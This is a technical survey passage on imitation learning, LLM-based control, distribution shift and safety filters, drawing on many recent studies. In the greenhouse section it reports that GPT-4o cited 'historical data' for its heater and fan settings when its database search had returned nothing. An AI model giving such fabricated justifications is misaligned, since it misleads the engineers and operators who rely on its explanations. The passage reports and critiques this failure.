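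### Hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt

Even if one transcript teaches a model mainly style, several hundred might teach it the task. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its results are a historical baseline and cannot show what current models do.

The team placed between 0 and 512 complete demonstrations in a prompt of up to a million tokens. The prompt did not describe the task, so the model had to work it out from the examples and then act in a new episode. The six tasks were tic-tac-toe, chess, crosswords, finding a target on a grid, an Atari game and making a simulated cheetah run. Programs produced the demonstrations. In chess, for example, the expert was Stockfish at full strength.

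More demonstrations often had little effect. In chess, the models nearly always lost to the weakest version of Stockfish, however many games were in the prompt. On the cheetah task, most models improved with one or two demonstrations but got worse with more, and the best model reached about half the expert's score. However, Gemini models found the target on the grid more reliably with more examples when the prompt gave positions as coordinates. The Gemini 1.5 models also improved with more examples when the prompt showed the grid as an image. Two of OpenAI's o1 models reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 demonstrations.

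Extra examples made little difference on crosswords because a solved crossword shows the format of an answer, but its words rarely help with the next puzzle. The models o1 and o1-preview solved most of the crosswords however many examples they had, presumably because they already knew the words.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a control in which the test episode was identical to the one demonstration in the prompt, so the model only had to copy. All models except o1-mini did this well, so an inability to read a demonstration or write an action does not explain their failures elsewhere. Those failures could have come from difficulty in generalising to new situations or in using very long prompts. The control does not distinguish between these because it used only one demonstration.

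### A greenhouse with past records on request

Instead of being given a very long prompt, a model can look up the records it needs. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had GPT-4o run the heater and fan of a real greenhouse about half a metre wide, with a live plant inside. One version received only instructions and the current temperatures. A second could search a database of earlier experiments, and a third could test settings on a model that predicted the temperature.

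All versions roughly followed the target temperature. The version with past records and one of those with a predictor had the lowest average errors, but the version with instructions alone was close behind. The extra help changed the style of control more than its accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to change the control priorities. When the researchers asked for minimal fan use, the versions with predictors used the fan less but did worse when the target temperature fell, because the fan was the main means of cooling.

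GPT-4o cited "historical data" as the reason for its greenhouse settings after the database search had failed and returned no temperature records. This failure matters for any system that relies on a model's explanations. The greenhouse was at 28.4°C, the target was 31.0°C and the room was at 22.6°C. GPT-4o set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan.

The setting was unfounded and probably also wrong. The heater would supply 75 watts, while the fan, at its maximum airflow of 68 cubic metres per hour, would remove about 130 watts, according to the basic physical equation that Rasheed and colleagues use for the greenhouse. The equation is a simplification, but it predicts that the setting would have cooled a greenhouse that needed warming. The problem was not apparent from the stated reason but was obvious from the log of database searches. An engineer who wants to trace decisions should therefore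 keep the log and check the explanation like any other output.

### Controllers that a language model writes

Instead of asking a model for every action, engineers can ask it once for a program. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, do this with a method called PromptPO, which uses no demonstrations:

1. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives Python code that describes the observations, the possible actions and the reward. It gets no description of how the world responds to actions.
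2. The model writes a function for evaluating test runs, then ten candidate policies.
3. A simulator runs the candidates, and the one with the highest reward goes back to the model with its results.
4. The model comments on what happened and writes new candidates, and the cycle repeats.

The programs equalled or beat the best of several standard RL algorithms on 15 of 19 tasks. On 11 tasks, PromptPO needed less than a tenth as much practice in the simulator. In simulations of insulin dosing and of automated cars merging onto a motorway, it scored higher than RL did within the training budget. It did worse on a set of tasks that required setting the torque of each joint in a simulated body, where good control is hard to express as rules.

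Some of this success may come from memorization. In one early test, the program contained a maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers switched to their own maze. PromptPO still matched RL on newly generated grid worlds, which the model could not have seen. Its programs there estimated the effects of moves from experience and ran a standard planning algorithm, which suggests that general knowledge of how to plan can be enough.

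The comparison was deliberately unequal because the RL algorithms were trained from scratch, and it did not include imitation learning. PromptPO also needs a reward function and a simulator, which behaviour cloning does not. To define the reward function for insulin dosing, someone must decide how much worse dangerously low blood sugar is than high blood sugar.

Demonstrations can supply what the instructions leave vague. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, asked an expert to describe a strategy in words and had GPT-4o turn the description into a small network with named variables. Behaviour cloning then set the numbers. For a racing game, the expert advised steering less at high speed, and GPT-4o wrote

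steering = w × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − speed)

where speed is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the demonstrations determine the weight w. With w = 1 and a heading error of 0.5, the car steers by 0.4 at a speed of 0.2 but by only 0.05 at a speed of 0.9. An ordinary network has to discover this rule from examples, and with only two demonstrations, one such network spun off the track.

The structured policies learned to drive the car from five demonstrations by a person and to land a simulated spacecraft from five by a program. In the landing task, the structured policy had 15 adjustable numbers and succeeded at least 7 percentage points more often than a network with about 25 times as many. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the actions in the racing task, the structured policy kept about 65% of its reward, while the ordinary network's performance fell much more steeply.

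The advantage in this experiment came from the expert's verbal advice, which the ordinary network never received. The language model was a convenience, since the results were almost identical when a researcher wrote the code from the same description. Zhu and colleagues note that such advice is easier to get for aircraft controls than for tasks that need more nuance, such as moving through a crowd.

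A language model can also write a program that acts as the teacher. In Werner, Chu and colleagues' *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), such a program corrects a learner in simulation. If the learner's movement points in nearly the same direction as the program's, the learner keeps control and the step counts as good. Otherwise the robot carries out the program's movement, and training gives that correction extra weight. If 20 of 100 steps are corrected, each correction counts five times as much as a good step.

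The learner did better than one trained by behaviour cloning, and about as well as or better than one with a human teacher. It is worth training because it works from a camera on the robot's arm, whereas the teacher program reads the state of the simulated scene directly. The teacher is thus another expert with information that the learner lacks, and its mistakes pass to the learner unless they make the task visibly fail. Werner and colleagues therefore discard runs that take too long.

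Language models can also write the goal and leave the movements to an optimising controller, but this usually requires an engineer to put worked mathematical examples in the prompt. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces those examples with demonstrations. It uses a form of IRL to infer the goal and limits of each demonstrated subtask, and learns a map that connects them to a numerical representation of the subtask's description. The language model then only has to divide a new command into subtasks.

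Before the robot moves, the system checks whether each new subtask resembles the demonstrated ones. It expresses the new subtask's description as a weighted combination of the demonstrated descriptions and rejects the subtask if the weights are large. But the formula, as published, doesn't account for any part of the new description that the demonstrated ones cannot reproduce, so a completely unrelated command could produce weights near zero and pass the check.

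### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) compares in-context imitation with fine-tuning on the same test. A simulated agent has ten possible levels of stored energy and must choose at each step whether to charge or work. Working earns a larger reward when the level is high but tends to lower it. The chance that an action changes the level differs from task to task, so the best policy also differs.

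Both versions of the model received two demonstrations of each new task in the prompt, generated by a program that had computed the best policy. The table gives the share of the best possible reward that each policy lost:

| Decisions per run | Random actions | In-context imitation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

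Two examples clearly helped the model without fine-tuning on short runs, but on runs of 15 decisions it did little better than chance. Fine-tuning fixed much of this but needed far more data, with 15 demonstrations from each of 3,200 related tasks, or 48,000 in all. With only 100 training tasks, the fine-tuned model still lost about 30% on the longest runs.

The fine-tuned model still depended on its prompt. When the two examples showed random rather than good behaviour, it lost about 20% on the shortest runs and did worse than the untuned model with good examples. It performed well under one kind of external shift, in which it was trained on tasks where actions changed the energy level at least half the time and tested on tasks where they did so only 30% to 50% of the time.

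Zhang and colleagues also analysed a much simpler model mathematically. If later rewards count almost as much as early ones, its expected loss satisfies roughly

loss² ≤ A × T/m + B/K²

where T is the number of decisions, m is the number of demonstrations in the prompt, K is the number of training demonstrations, and A and B are constants. The two kinds of demonstration reduce different terms, so neither can fully replace the other. However, the proof assumes that the model's estimates stay accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. It therefore assumes away the worst effects of policy-induced shift.

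### A small model for reactor control

Fine-tuning can also turn a small language model into a specialist. In Lee, Roy and colleagues' *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a model with 360 million weights controls the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. Given the current and target power, it writes six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two banks of control rods. The model first learned what valid commands look like from examples without power levels, and then learned which commands produce which changes in power. Without the first stage, almost every command failed.

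The demonstrations were successful commands from a simulator, not records of human operators. The team tested each model on 2,000 new cases:

| Training scenarios | Final power within 5% of target | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

An open-loop test would have missed much of this progress. For commands that moved only the first bank, the predicted rod position differed from the recorded one by about 26 steps out of 180 with the smallest dataset and 27 with the largest. Many different commands produce the same power, so a policy can choose a different command from the recorded one and still produce the correct power.

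Lee and colleagues report that the model moved only the second bank in 76% of cases, although such commands made up about 30% of the training data. They interpret this as the model optimising for reliability instead of imitating, but the training data contained no failures from which it could have learned which commands were unreliable. The preference was also just as strong (78%) in the model trained on 1,000 scenarios, when such commands still failed more than half the time, which is further evidence against their interpretation.

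Almost all of the final model's 53 failures came from commands that moved both banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. Engineers could reject those commands or test every command in the simulator before using it. None of the 2,000 cases ended more than 10% from the target, but by the rule of three, the rate of such large errors could still be as high as about 0.15% under the same conditions.

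Those conditions were narrow. The rods always started in the same positions, the sensors never failed, and the model gave one command per case with no chance to correct it, so errors could not compound from one decision to the next. A simple controller with six settings reached the 5% target in 75.8% of cases, but the team did not test the more advanced controllers they describe as state of the art. They also did not test a large prompted model on the task, so the results do not show that a small specialist model beats a general one.

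### Retrieving demonstrations at run time

Training normally encodes demonstrations in a model's weights. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavior Predictive Control, which instead stores the demonstrations and looks them up while the robot runs. The method involves no language model, but as in in-context imitation, the policy uses the examples at every step.

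The system compares the robot's last few observations and actions, z, with stored stretches of demonstration. It selects the most relevant ones and places them side by side in a matrix H. It then looks for weights g, which must sum to 1, that rebuild the recent past from the stored ones:

minimise ½ ‖Hg − z‖² + λ‖g‖

The term with λ discourages large weights. The system applies the same weights to the actions that followed in the demonstrations and adds a small fitted correction.

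Suppose one driver was travelling at 10 m/s when 20 metres from a crossing and braked at 2.5 m/s², and another was travelling at 12 m/s and braked at 3.6. For a car at 11 m/s, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 reproduce the speed and give 3.05 m/s², very close to the 3.03 needed to stop at the line. The weights can also be negative, which allows some extrapolation. At 13 m/s, they are −0.5 and 1.5, and the result is 4.15 against a requirement of 4.23. At 16 m/s, far outside the records, they are −2 and 3, and the result is 5.8 when the car needs 6.4. If it held that rate, it would enter the crossing at about 18 km/h. (These figures leave out the λ term and the correction.)

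In a comparison on a real robot arm, fine-tuning π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, took 20 hours, while fitting the retrieval system to the same demonstrations took 30 to 120 seconds.

| Task | Retrieval | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a bag of coffee beans on a drawer | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Putting a sponge in a drawer | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Moving a bag to the opposite plate | 34 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

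The last result mainly reflects a difference in memory. When the bag is halfway between the plates, the current image does not show where it came from. π0.5 had only that image, whereas the retrieval system also used the recent past. A version of π0.5 with memory might have closed the gap. Over eight simulated tasks, π0.5 averaged 77% and the retrieval system averaged 73%.

The method also flew a small drone through gates, using three demonstrations for a simple loop and four for a figure of eight. It completed all ten loops but failed two of the ten figures of eight, both times because different parts of the route looked alike.

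Engineers can see which demonstrations contributed to an action, and with what weights, so they can find and delete a bad one. This tracing is incomplete because the action also depends on a fitted correction, which takes the retrieved demonstrations as input but gets its settings from the whole dataset. Without the correction, average success on the simulated tasks fell from 73% to 42%. To remove all of a deleted demonstration's influence, engineers would need to refit these settings, which takes seconds or minutes.

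Adang and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval cannot supply a recovery that is missing from the demonstrations. Their error analysis does not guarantee stability or safety either.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Demonstrations of the task | Speed in use | Repeatability | Traceability | Behaviour under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | None | Typically 0.3 to 1.7 seconds per radio reply | Wording varies, average scores are stable | Logs are useful, stated reasons can be false | Own errors can build up in the conversation |
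| In-context imitation | 1 transcript to 512 episodes | Similar, but long prompts add computation | As above | The examples are visible, their influence is not | Mixed results from new starting points |
| Fine-tuning (energy task) | 1,500 to 48,000, plus 2 in the prompt | No figure | Takes the most probable action | Low | Good in modest tests |
| Fine-tuning (reactor) | 1,000 to 100,000 | Milliseconds | Errors vary little with the most data | Low | Not tested with faults or new rod positions |
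| Program from PromptPO | None, but needs a reward and a simulator | No model call needed | The program is fixed, a new search may differ | People can read the code | Depends on the rules in the code |
| Structured policy | About 5, plus verbal advice | Very little computation | Fixed after training | Variables have meanings | Good with noisy actions |
| Retrieval | 3 or 4 for the drone, up to 1,000 elsewhere | 75 to 100 actions a second | Fixed after fitting | High, but incomplete | Weak far from the records |

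The rows come from different tasks, so the table describes the approaches but does not rank them. Fair comparisons exist only within individual studies:

| Comparison | Same task? | Same data? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with and without a transcript, Ghazanfari and colleagues | Yes | Yes, apart from the transcript |
| In-context imitation and fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Same prompt, but up to 48,000 more demonstrations for fine-tuning |
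| Structured and ordinary networks, Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Same demonstrations, but verbal advice for only one |
| Retrieval and π0.5 on a real robot, Adang and colleagues | Yes | Same demonstrations, but π0.5 had earlier robot training |
| PromptPO and RL, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | Yes | No, each gathered its own practice runs |
| Reactor model and simple controllers, Lee and colleagues | Yes | No, the controllers used a few calibration runs |

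None of these comparisons tests a prompted language model against ordinary behaviour cloning on the same human demonstrations of a safety-critical job, so they cannot show which is safer.

Some language models are too slow to control some systems directly. The slowest model in the air traffic test typically took 1.74 seconds to reply, in which time a car at 15 m/s travels 26 metres. If decisions are made 75 times a second, the car travels only 20 centimetres between them. The delay matters less when controlling a greenhouse. For tasks that need fast reactions, a language model can write the controller or help to train it in advance.

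Repeatability is a particular problem when the model runs on a vendor's servers. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the vendor can update it at any time, so a later test may give different results. If a hospital had tested a prompted dosing system on 300 cases, an update could mean that those results no longer applied, even if the hospital had changed nothing. A fixed program, or a model whose weights the hospital stores itself, avoids this problem, but it also stays the same when the patients or equipment change.

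## When the world changes

A policy with fixed weights keeps acting on what it learned after the roads, patients or equipment change. The remedy for this external shift depends on what changed and whether the old demonstrations still show the right action.

### Four kinds of change

*Appearance* changes when the same situation produces a different observation. If a garage fits a wider lens to a car's camera, a pedestrian 45 metres away looks as small as one at 60 metres did before. The old demonstrations still contain the right actions, but pair them with images the policy will no longer receive. Something similar probably happened to Yee and colleagues' surgical robot, whose phase-recognition network failed with a different endoscope.

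*Dynamics* change when the same action has a different effect. Suppose a greenhouse owner replaces a 100-watt heater with a 200-watt one. A setting of 75% used to supply 75 watts and now supplies 150. The operator's target temperature is still valid, but the recorded settings are not.

The *mix of cases* changes when familiar situations become more or less common. If a hospital's share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 40%, the old treatment records remain valid, but these patients had too little weight in training. Engineers can correct this by weighting each record from a patient over 80 by 4 (0.4/0.1) and every other record by 2/3 (0.6/0.9). The correction works only if the records include enough patients over 80.

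The right action can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose a trial shows that five days of an antibiotic work as well as ten. The old records now show the wrong treatment, and adding new ones isn't enough. A policy trained with squared error on 1,000 ten-day records and 50 five-day records would prescribe 9.8 days. Giving each new record 20 times the weight would produce 7.5 days, which no doctor recommends. Engineers have to remove the old records, relabel them, or give the policy an input showing which guideline applies.

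Real events often combine these changes. Snow alters both the camera image and the grip of the tyres. A car trained in Boston and moved to Singapore must handle unfamiliar streets and also drive on the left.

### How far performance falls

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed one condition at a time. They trained driving policies mainly on rural roads on dry summer days and tested them in closed loop, in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real recordings. Moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each cut the success rate by 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals cut it by 10%, and rain cut it by 7%.

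A network that learned to interpret images only from these recordings succeeded in 63% of runs after one change and 49% after three. Networks that used image features from large pretrained models stayed above 80% throughout. The best of them averaged 88.5% but took 2.4 seconds per decision, far too long for driving. Another reached 86.4% and took about 0.07 seconds per decision. Each run lasted less than seven seconds, so even the best network failed roughly once per minute of driving.

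The figures for single changes may partly reflect which roads the recordings showed. The best network succeeded in 61% of runs on urban roads by day and 85% by night, even though night added another difference from its training conditions. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes important edges easier to see. The daytime recordings may also contain harder roads.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added artificial weather and sensor faults to recorded drives. The table shows open-loop results for the planner UniAD. The brightness, fog, snow and noise effects are at the harshest of five settings, and the combined fault in the last row is at the middle one:

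| Condition | Average path error | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.94 m | 0.29% |
| Brightness change | 0.98 m | 0.33% |
| Fog | 1.03 m | 0.32% |
| Snow | 1.18 m | 0.97% |
| Image noise | 1.38 m | 0.95% |
| Motion blur, with typical errors of 1 m in position and 2° in heading | 1.68 m | 1.30% |

Artificial fog hardly affected UniAD, but it raised the collision rate of an older planner, ST-P3, from 1.6% to 5.4%. The test compares each planner's path with those of recorded drivers who had a clear view, so a planner that sensibly slowed down in the fog would get a larger path error.

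*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoided this problem by testing policies on both the familiar and the altered version of each CARLA route. The success rates of seven learned policies were on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes. TransFuser++, one of the strongest, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

The size of the drop depended on how the policies had to respond to the change. For the four strongest policies, a score combining success and driving quality fell by 7% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around an unusual obstacle, and by 54% when they needed a behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. When a wall blocked the road, all four scored zero. Most of the walls showed a photograph of a road, and some policies steered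 as if that road were real.

Better vision alone would not fix these failures. The policy PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its score fell by 25%. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, the policy's score fell from 100 to zero. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, a shortcut that fails at construction sites without them. A rule-based program completed 95% of the changed routes, so most were possible to drive. The researchers had extended that program to handle the new situations, so its success is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better.

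A policy that ranks well on a standard benchmark may not be the best choice in a new place. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published policies and found that their benchmark rankings did not carry over to scenes at a new site with a pedestrian near the car's path. When the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of the policies' responses were genuine avoidance. Some policies looked safe only because they planned to travel a short distance.

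### Adapting to new conditions

The most direct remedy is to record experts in the new conditions. When Mallak and Maalouf added night-time recordings of rural roads to the training data, success on urban roads by day rose from 61% to 70%, and success in the original conditions fell by less than two points. More recordings of the same conditions helped less. Mallak and Maalouf attribute a gain of 11.8 points to increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14, but that comparison also changes the season from spring to summer. When both sets of drives were recorded in summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

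Collecting new demonstrations takes time, and the first snowfall may come before anyone has recorded any driving in snow. In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a prompted language model to bad weather and dense traffic during the drive. The few examples their method uses are the model's own past decisions with scores attached, so it is not in-context imitation.

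Once per second of simulated time, the model receives a description of the road, the nearby vehicles, the weather and its earlier decisions. It then chooses whether to accelerate, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes, and rates its choice for safety, efficiency and comfort. Later prompts include this rating, and the model's weights never change.

The researchers scored safety from 0 to 1, where 1 means the predicted time to a collision stayed above a threshold. Across four kinds of weather and three levels of traffic, the adaptation raised the average safety score from 0.54 to 0.99 at a highway junction and from 0.79 to 0.90 at a city crossing.

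Traffic caused most of the difficulty. At the junction, the unadapted model scored at least 0.98 in every kind of weather when traffic was normal. With three times as many vehicles, it scored 0.07 in clear weather and 0.37 in the worst weather. The results are therefore weak evidence about adapting to rain or fog. Much of the gain also required no memory of past decisions. A model that generated three options and took the highest-scoring one averaged 0.95 at the junction and 0.85 at the crossing, though it sometimes drove very slowly.

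A model's ratings of its own decisions are a weak basis for adapting to dangerous conditions. If the model underestimates how slippery a wet road is, it will probably rate its own late braking highly.

Fang and colleagues instead adjust about 0.1% of the network's weights, on average, as new images arrive. The adjustments are meant to make the network more confident about what is in the images and to bring its earlier plan closer to the path the car actually took. The system keeps an adjustment only if it brings the plan closer to that path. Averaged over six planners, this removed 36% of the path error and 30% of the collisions added by severe image noise. For a SparseDrive planner trained only in Boston, it removed 10% to 36% of the added path error in three parts of Singapore.

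These gains may be smaller on the road. A person was driving in the recordings, so the car's actual path was in effect a fresh human demonstration. Once the planner controls the car, the car roughly follows the plan, so comparing the two mostly confirms the plan. However, Fang and colleagues describe a simulated closed-loop drive in which the adapted planner avoided a collision that the original planner had. Their method also needs accurate positioning. With typical errors of 4 metres and 10°, it removed none of UniAD's added path error.

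### Detecting unfamiliar states

A system that cannot adapt should at least detect situations it cannot handle. Some of the takeover methods do this by comparing the actions of several copies of the policy, trained from different random starting weights. On a familiar approach to a crossing, five copies might all brake at between 2.4 and 2.6 m/s². In fog, they might range from 0.2 to 3.8 m/s², which suggests that the training data did not determine how hard to brake. But copies trained on the same data can share a mistake. If all five learned to change lanes only for traffic cones, they will all drive into a building site that has none, and comparing their actions will not reveal the error.

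Another way is to measure how far an observation lies from the training data:

d(o) = min over i of ‖φ(o) − φ(oᵢ)‖

Here φ converts an image into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network, and the formula takes the distance to the closest training image oᵢ. This can detect a novel image even when all the copies agree on it, but the result depends on which features φ picks out. A wall with a photograph of a road on it may be close to ordinary road images, while a harmless pink lorry may be far from all of them.

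Both methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold so that the false-alarm rate is known. Suppose engineers set aside 19 drives that they did not use in training, pick one random frame from each, and calculate its distance d. To allow false alarms in at most α = 10% of familiar frames, they sort the n = 19 distances and take number

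k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 18th smallest distance is 4.1, the system raises an alarm above 4.1. A frame from a new familiar drive is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The argument works for any network, however bad, and for any distribution of distances.

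Its central assumption is that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 20 frames is equally likely. Successive frames from one drive violate this assumption because they resemble each other, so the engineers took one frame per drive. External shift also violates it, because a frame from the first snowfall is more likely to take some places in the ranking than others.

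This is partly useful for an alarm, since a snowy frame should rank near the top. But the method guarantees only a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, not that the system will detect snow.

A change in conditions is more dangerous when engineers use conformal prediction to put a margin around an action, because the method assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the expert's braking falls within 0.4 m/s² of the policy's prediction in 90% of familiar cases. If the errors follow a bell curve and snow doubles their typical size, the same margin covers only 59% of cases, while the system still reports 90%. If only the mix of cases has changed, and engineers know by how much, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the old cases. They can't calculate the weights without knowing how the mix has changed.

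A 10% false-alarm rate is also useless in a car that checks ten times a second, because it produces a false alarm every second on average. Even a 0.1% rate would produce 36 an hour, and setting a threshold that strict requires data from at least 999 separate drives.

### Handing over to a person

*Context-Aware LLM-Based Safe Control Against Latent Risks* (Luu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes stopping the system and transferring control to a human supervisor as common responses to high uncertainty. A transfer takes time, and until it is complete, either the policy facing unfamiliar conditions or a simpler backup must control the system.

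Suppose the detector needs half a second to raise an alarm, and a person who has been looking away needs five seconds to understand the scene and take over. At speed v, with braking at 5 m/s² afterwards, the car needs a distance of

5.5v + v² / (2 × 5)

At 15 m/s, this comes to 105 metres. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, the car may reach an obstacle before the person touches the brake. The handover fits within 60 metres only at about 9.3 m/s (34 km/h) or slower, so the car must slow down by itself before it can rely on a person to take over.

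Learned policies often lack a fallback for unfamiliar situations. In tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, policies in such situations tended to keep following the lane when they should have stopped and waited. Engineers may have to program the fallback separately, and it has to suit the setting. Stopping is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

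External shift can also affect many systems at once. A remote centre that can help 5% of a fleet at any moment may cope easily with scattered breakdowns, but the first snowfall could leave every car in a city needing help within the same hour.

### Robust imitation and its guarantee

Naira Hovakimyan's research group at the University of Illinois works on systems that keep close to the expert's path without asking anyone for help. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, combine two methods:

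- Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL) trains the policy to match the expert's actions and also how those actions change when the state changes slightly. This limits policy-induced shift.
- An adaptive controller, L1-DRAC, predicts how the system should move and compares this with how it does move. It attributes the difference to a disturbance, filters out rapid fluctuations and adds a correction to the policy's action. This limits the effect of external shift and needs no training.

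The researchers measure the average distance between the real system's state and the state that the expert would have reached in a model without disturbances. They prove that, at every moment of the run, this distance satisfies

average distance ≤ ρ₁ + ρ₂

where ρ₁ comes from imperfect imitation and ρ₂ from the disturbances and errors in the model. With n demonstrations, ρ₁ shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. The other term, ρ₂, does not depend on n, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

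The guarantee requires a limit on the shift, which engineers must know in advance. If Λ is the part of the system's motion that the model leaves out, and x is the state, the limit is

‖Λ(x)‖² ≤ Δ² (1 + ‖x‖²)

with a known value of Δ and a similar limit on random disturbances. The expert's control must also make nearby paths converge at a known rate, and both policies must vary smoothly with the state.

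A simpler system shows why the limit matters. Suppose a car moves back towards its path at a speed proportional to its offset, so that it returns at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. If wind pushes it sideways at up to 0.1 m/s, the two effects balance at an offset of 0.2 metres, and a car that starts on the path never strays further. If the wind pushes at 0.5 m/s, the car can end up a metre away. The 0.2-metre bound no longer applies because it assumed a weaker wind. Similarly, once the real disturbance exceeds Δ, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the system may still work or may become unstable.

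Gahlawat and colleagues tested an imitation policy combined with an adaptive controller on a small simulated system with four state variables, using 20 demonstrations. Under disturbances, the policy became unstable on its own but stayed close to the expert with the adaptive controller.

The guarantee covers changes in dynamics and assumes that the system can measure its own state. It does not cover fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera. If the right action has changed, the method will hold the system more firmly to an outdated path. Staying close to the expert's path also does not ensure safety, because a car that stays within 50 centimetres of it can still hit something if the clearance is only 30 centimetres.

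Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, address this last problem by adding safety limits to the training. They simulated a drone that learned from ten demonstrations to fly a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. The safe region ended at 0.8 metres in two directions, so the expert's own path touched the boundary. Training penalised the policy whenever its next position x came too close, which for one boundary means

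x > 0.8 − ρ / √(δ/2)

where ρ is the assumed size of the shift and δ is the accepted risk of crossing either boundary. With ρ = 0.02 metres and δ = 5%, the drone should keep 13 centimetres inside the limit. If the true ρ is twice as large, it needs 25 centimetres.

The standard policies entered the forbidden region, even with the adaptive controller. The new policy followed the circle where it was safe and cut inside it near the boundaries. However, a penalty in training only discourages violations and cannot block an unsafe action in flight. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose ρ by experiment instead of calculating it, so the drone's safety was tested but not proven.

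### Limits enforced while the system runs

To block unsafe actions during use, engineers can place a filter between the policy and the controls. A *control barrier function* h(x) is a number that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it, and at h = 0 it may not go any further. Engineers can write the limit themselves or infer it from what experts avoid.

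For a car approaching a crossing, h can be the distance to the line minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v² / (2b)

where b is the hardest available braking. If the policy brakes at u, the condition becomes

u ≥ b (1 − αh/v)

With d = 45 metres, v = 15 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the stopping distance and h are both 22.5 metres, and the car must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more. The filter does not change the action of a policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the policy fails to detect the crossing and does not brake, the filter brakes at 1.25 m/s² and then harder as the margin shrinks.

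If the car starts with h at zero or above, the measurements and the model are correct, and the brakes can deliver the braking the filter commands, the car never crosses the line. The proof does not depend on how the policy was trained, so it holds even for a badly trained one. A real controller acts at intervals, so it needs a small extra margin.

The assumption about the brakes fails on ice. If the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop and is already too close at 45 metres, but the filter still calculates a margin of 22.5 metres. Engineers could set b to 2 m/s² from the start, which would keep the car safe on this ice. But even on a dry road, the car could then pass the 45-metre mark at no more than 48 km/h, and the guarantee would still fail on smoother ice. For other disturbances, engineers can tighten the condition by the fastest rate at which the disturbance could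 reduce h. The larger the shift they allow for, the more cautiously the system behaves in normal conditions.

The filter also protects only against dangers that someone has included in h. Luu and colleagues use a language model to suggest dangers that the sensors cannot detect. For example, the model may infer from a view of a stopped school bus that children could be hidden behind it, and write limits on speed and distance for an optimising controller to enforce. They tested this only in simulation. The controller can enforce such limits reliably, but the limits depend on the language model's guess and may be wrong.
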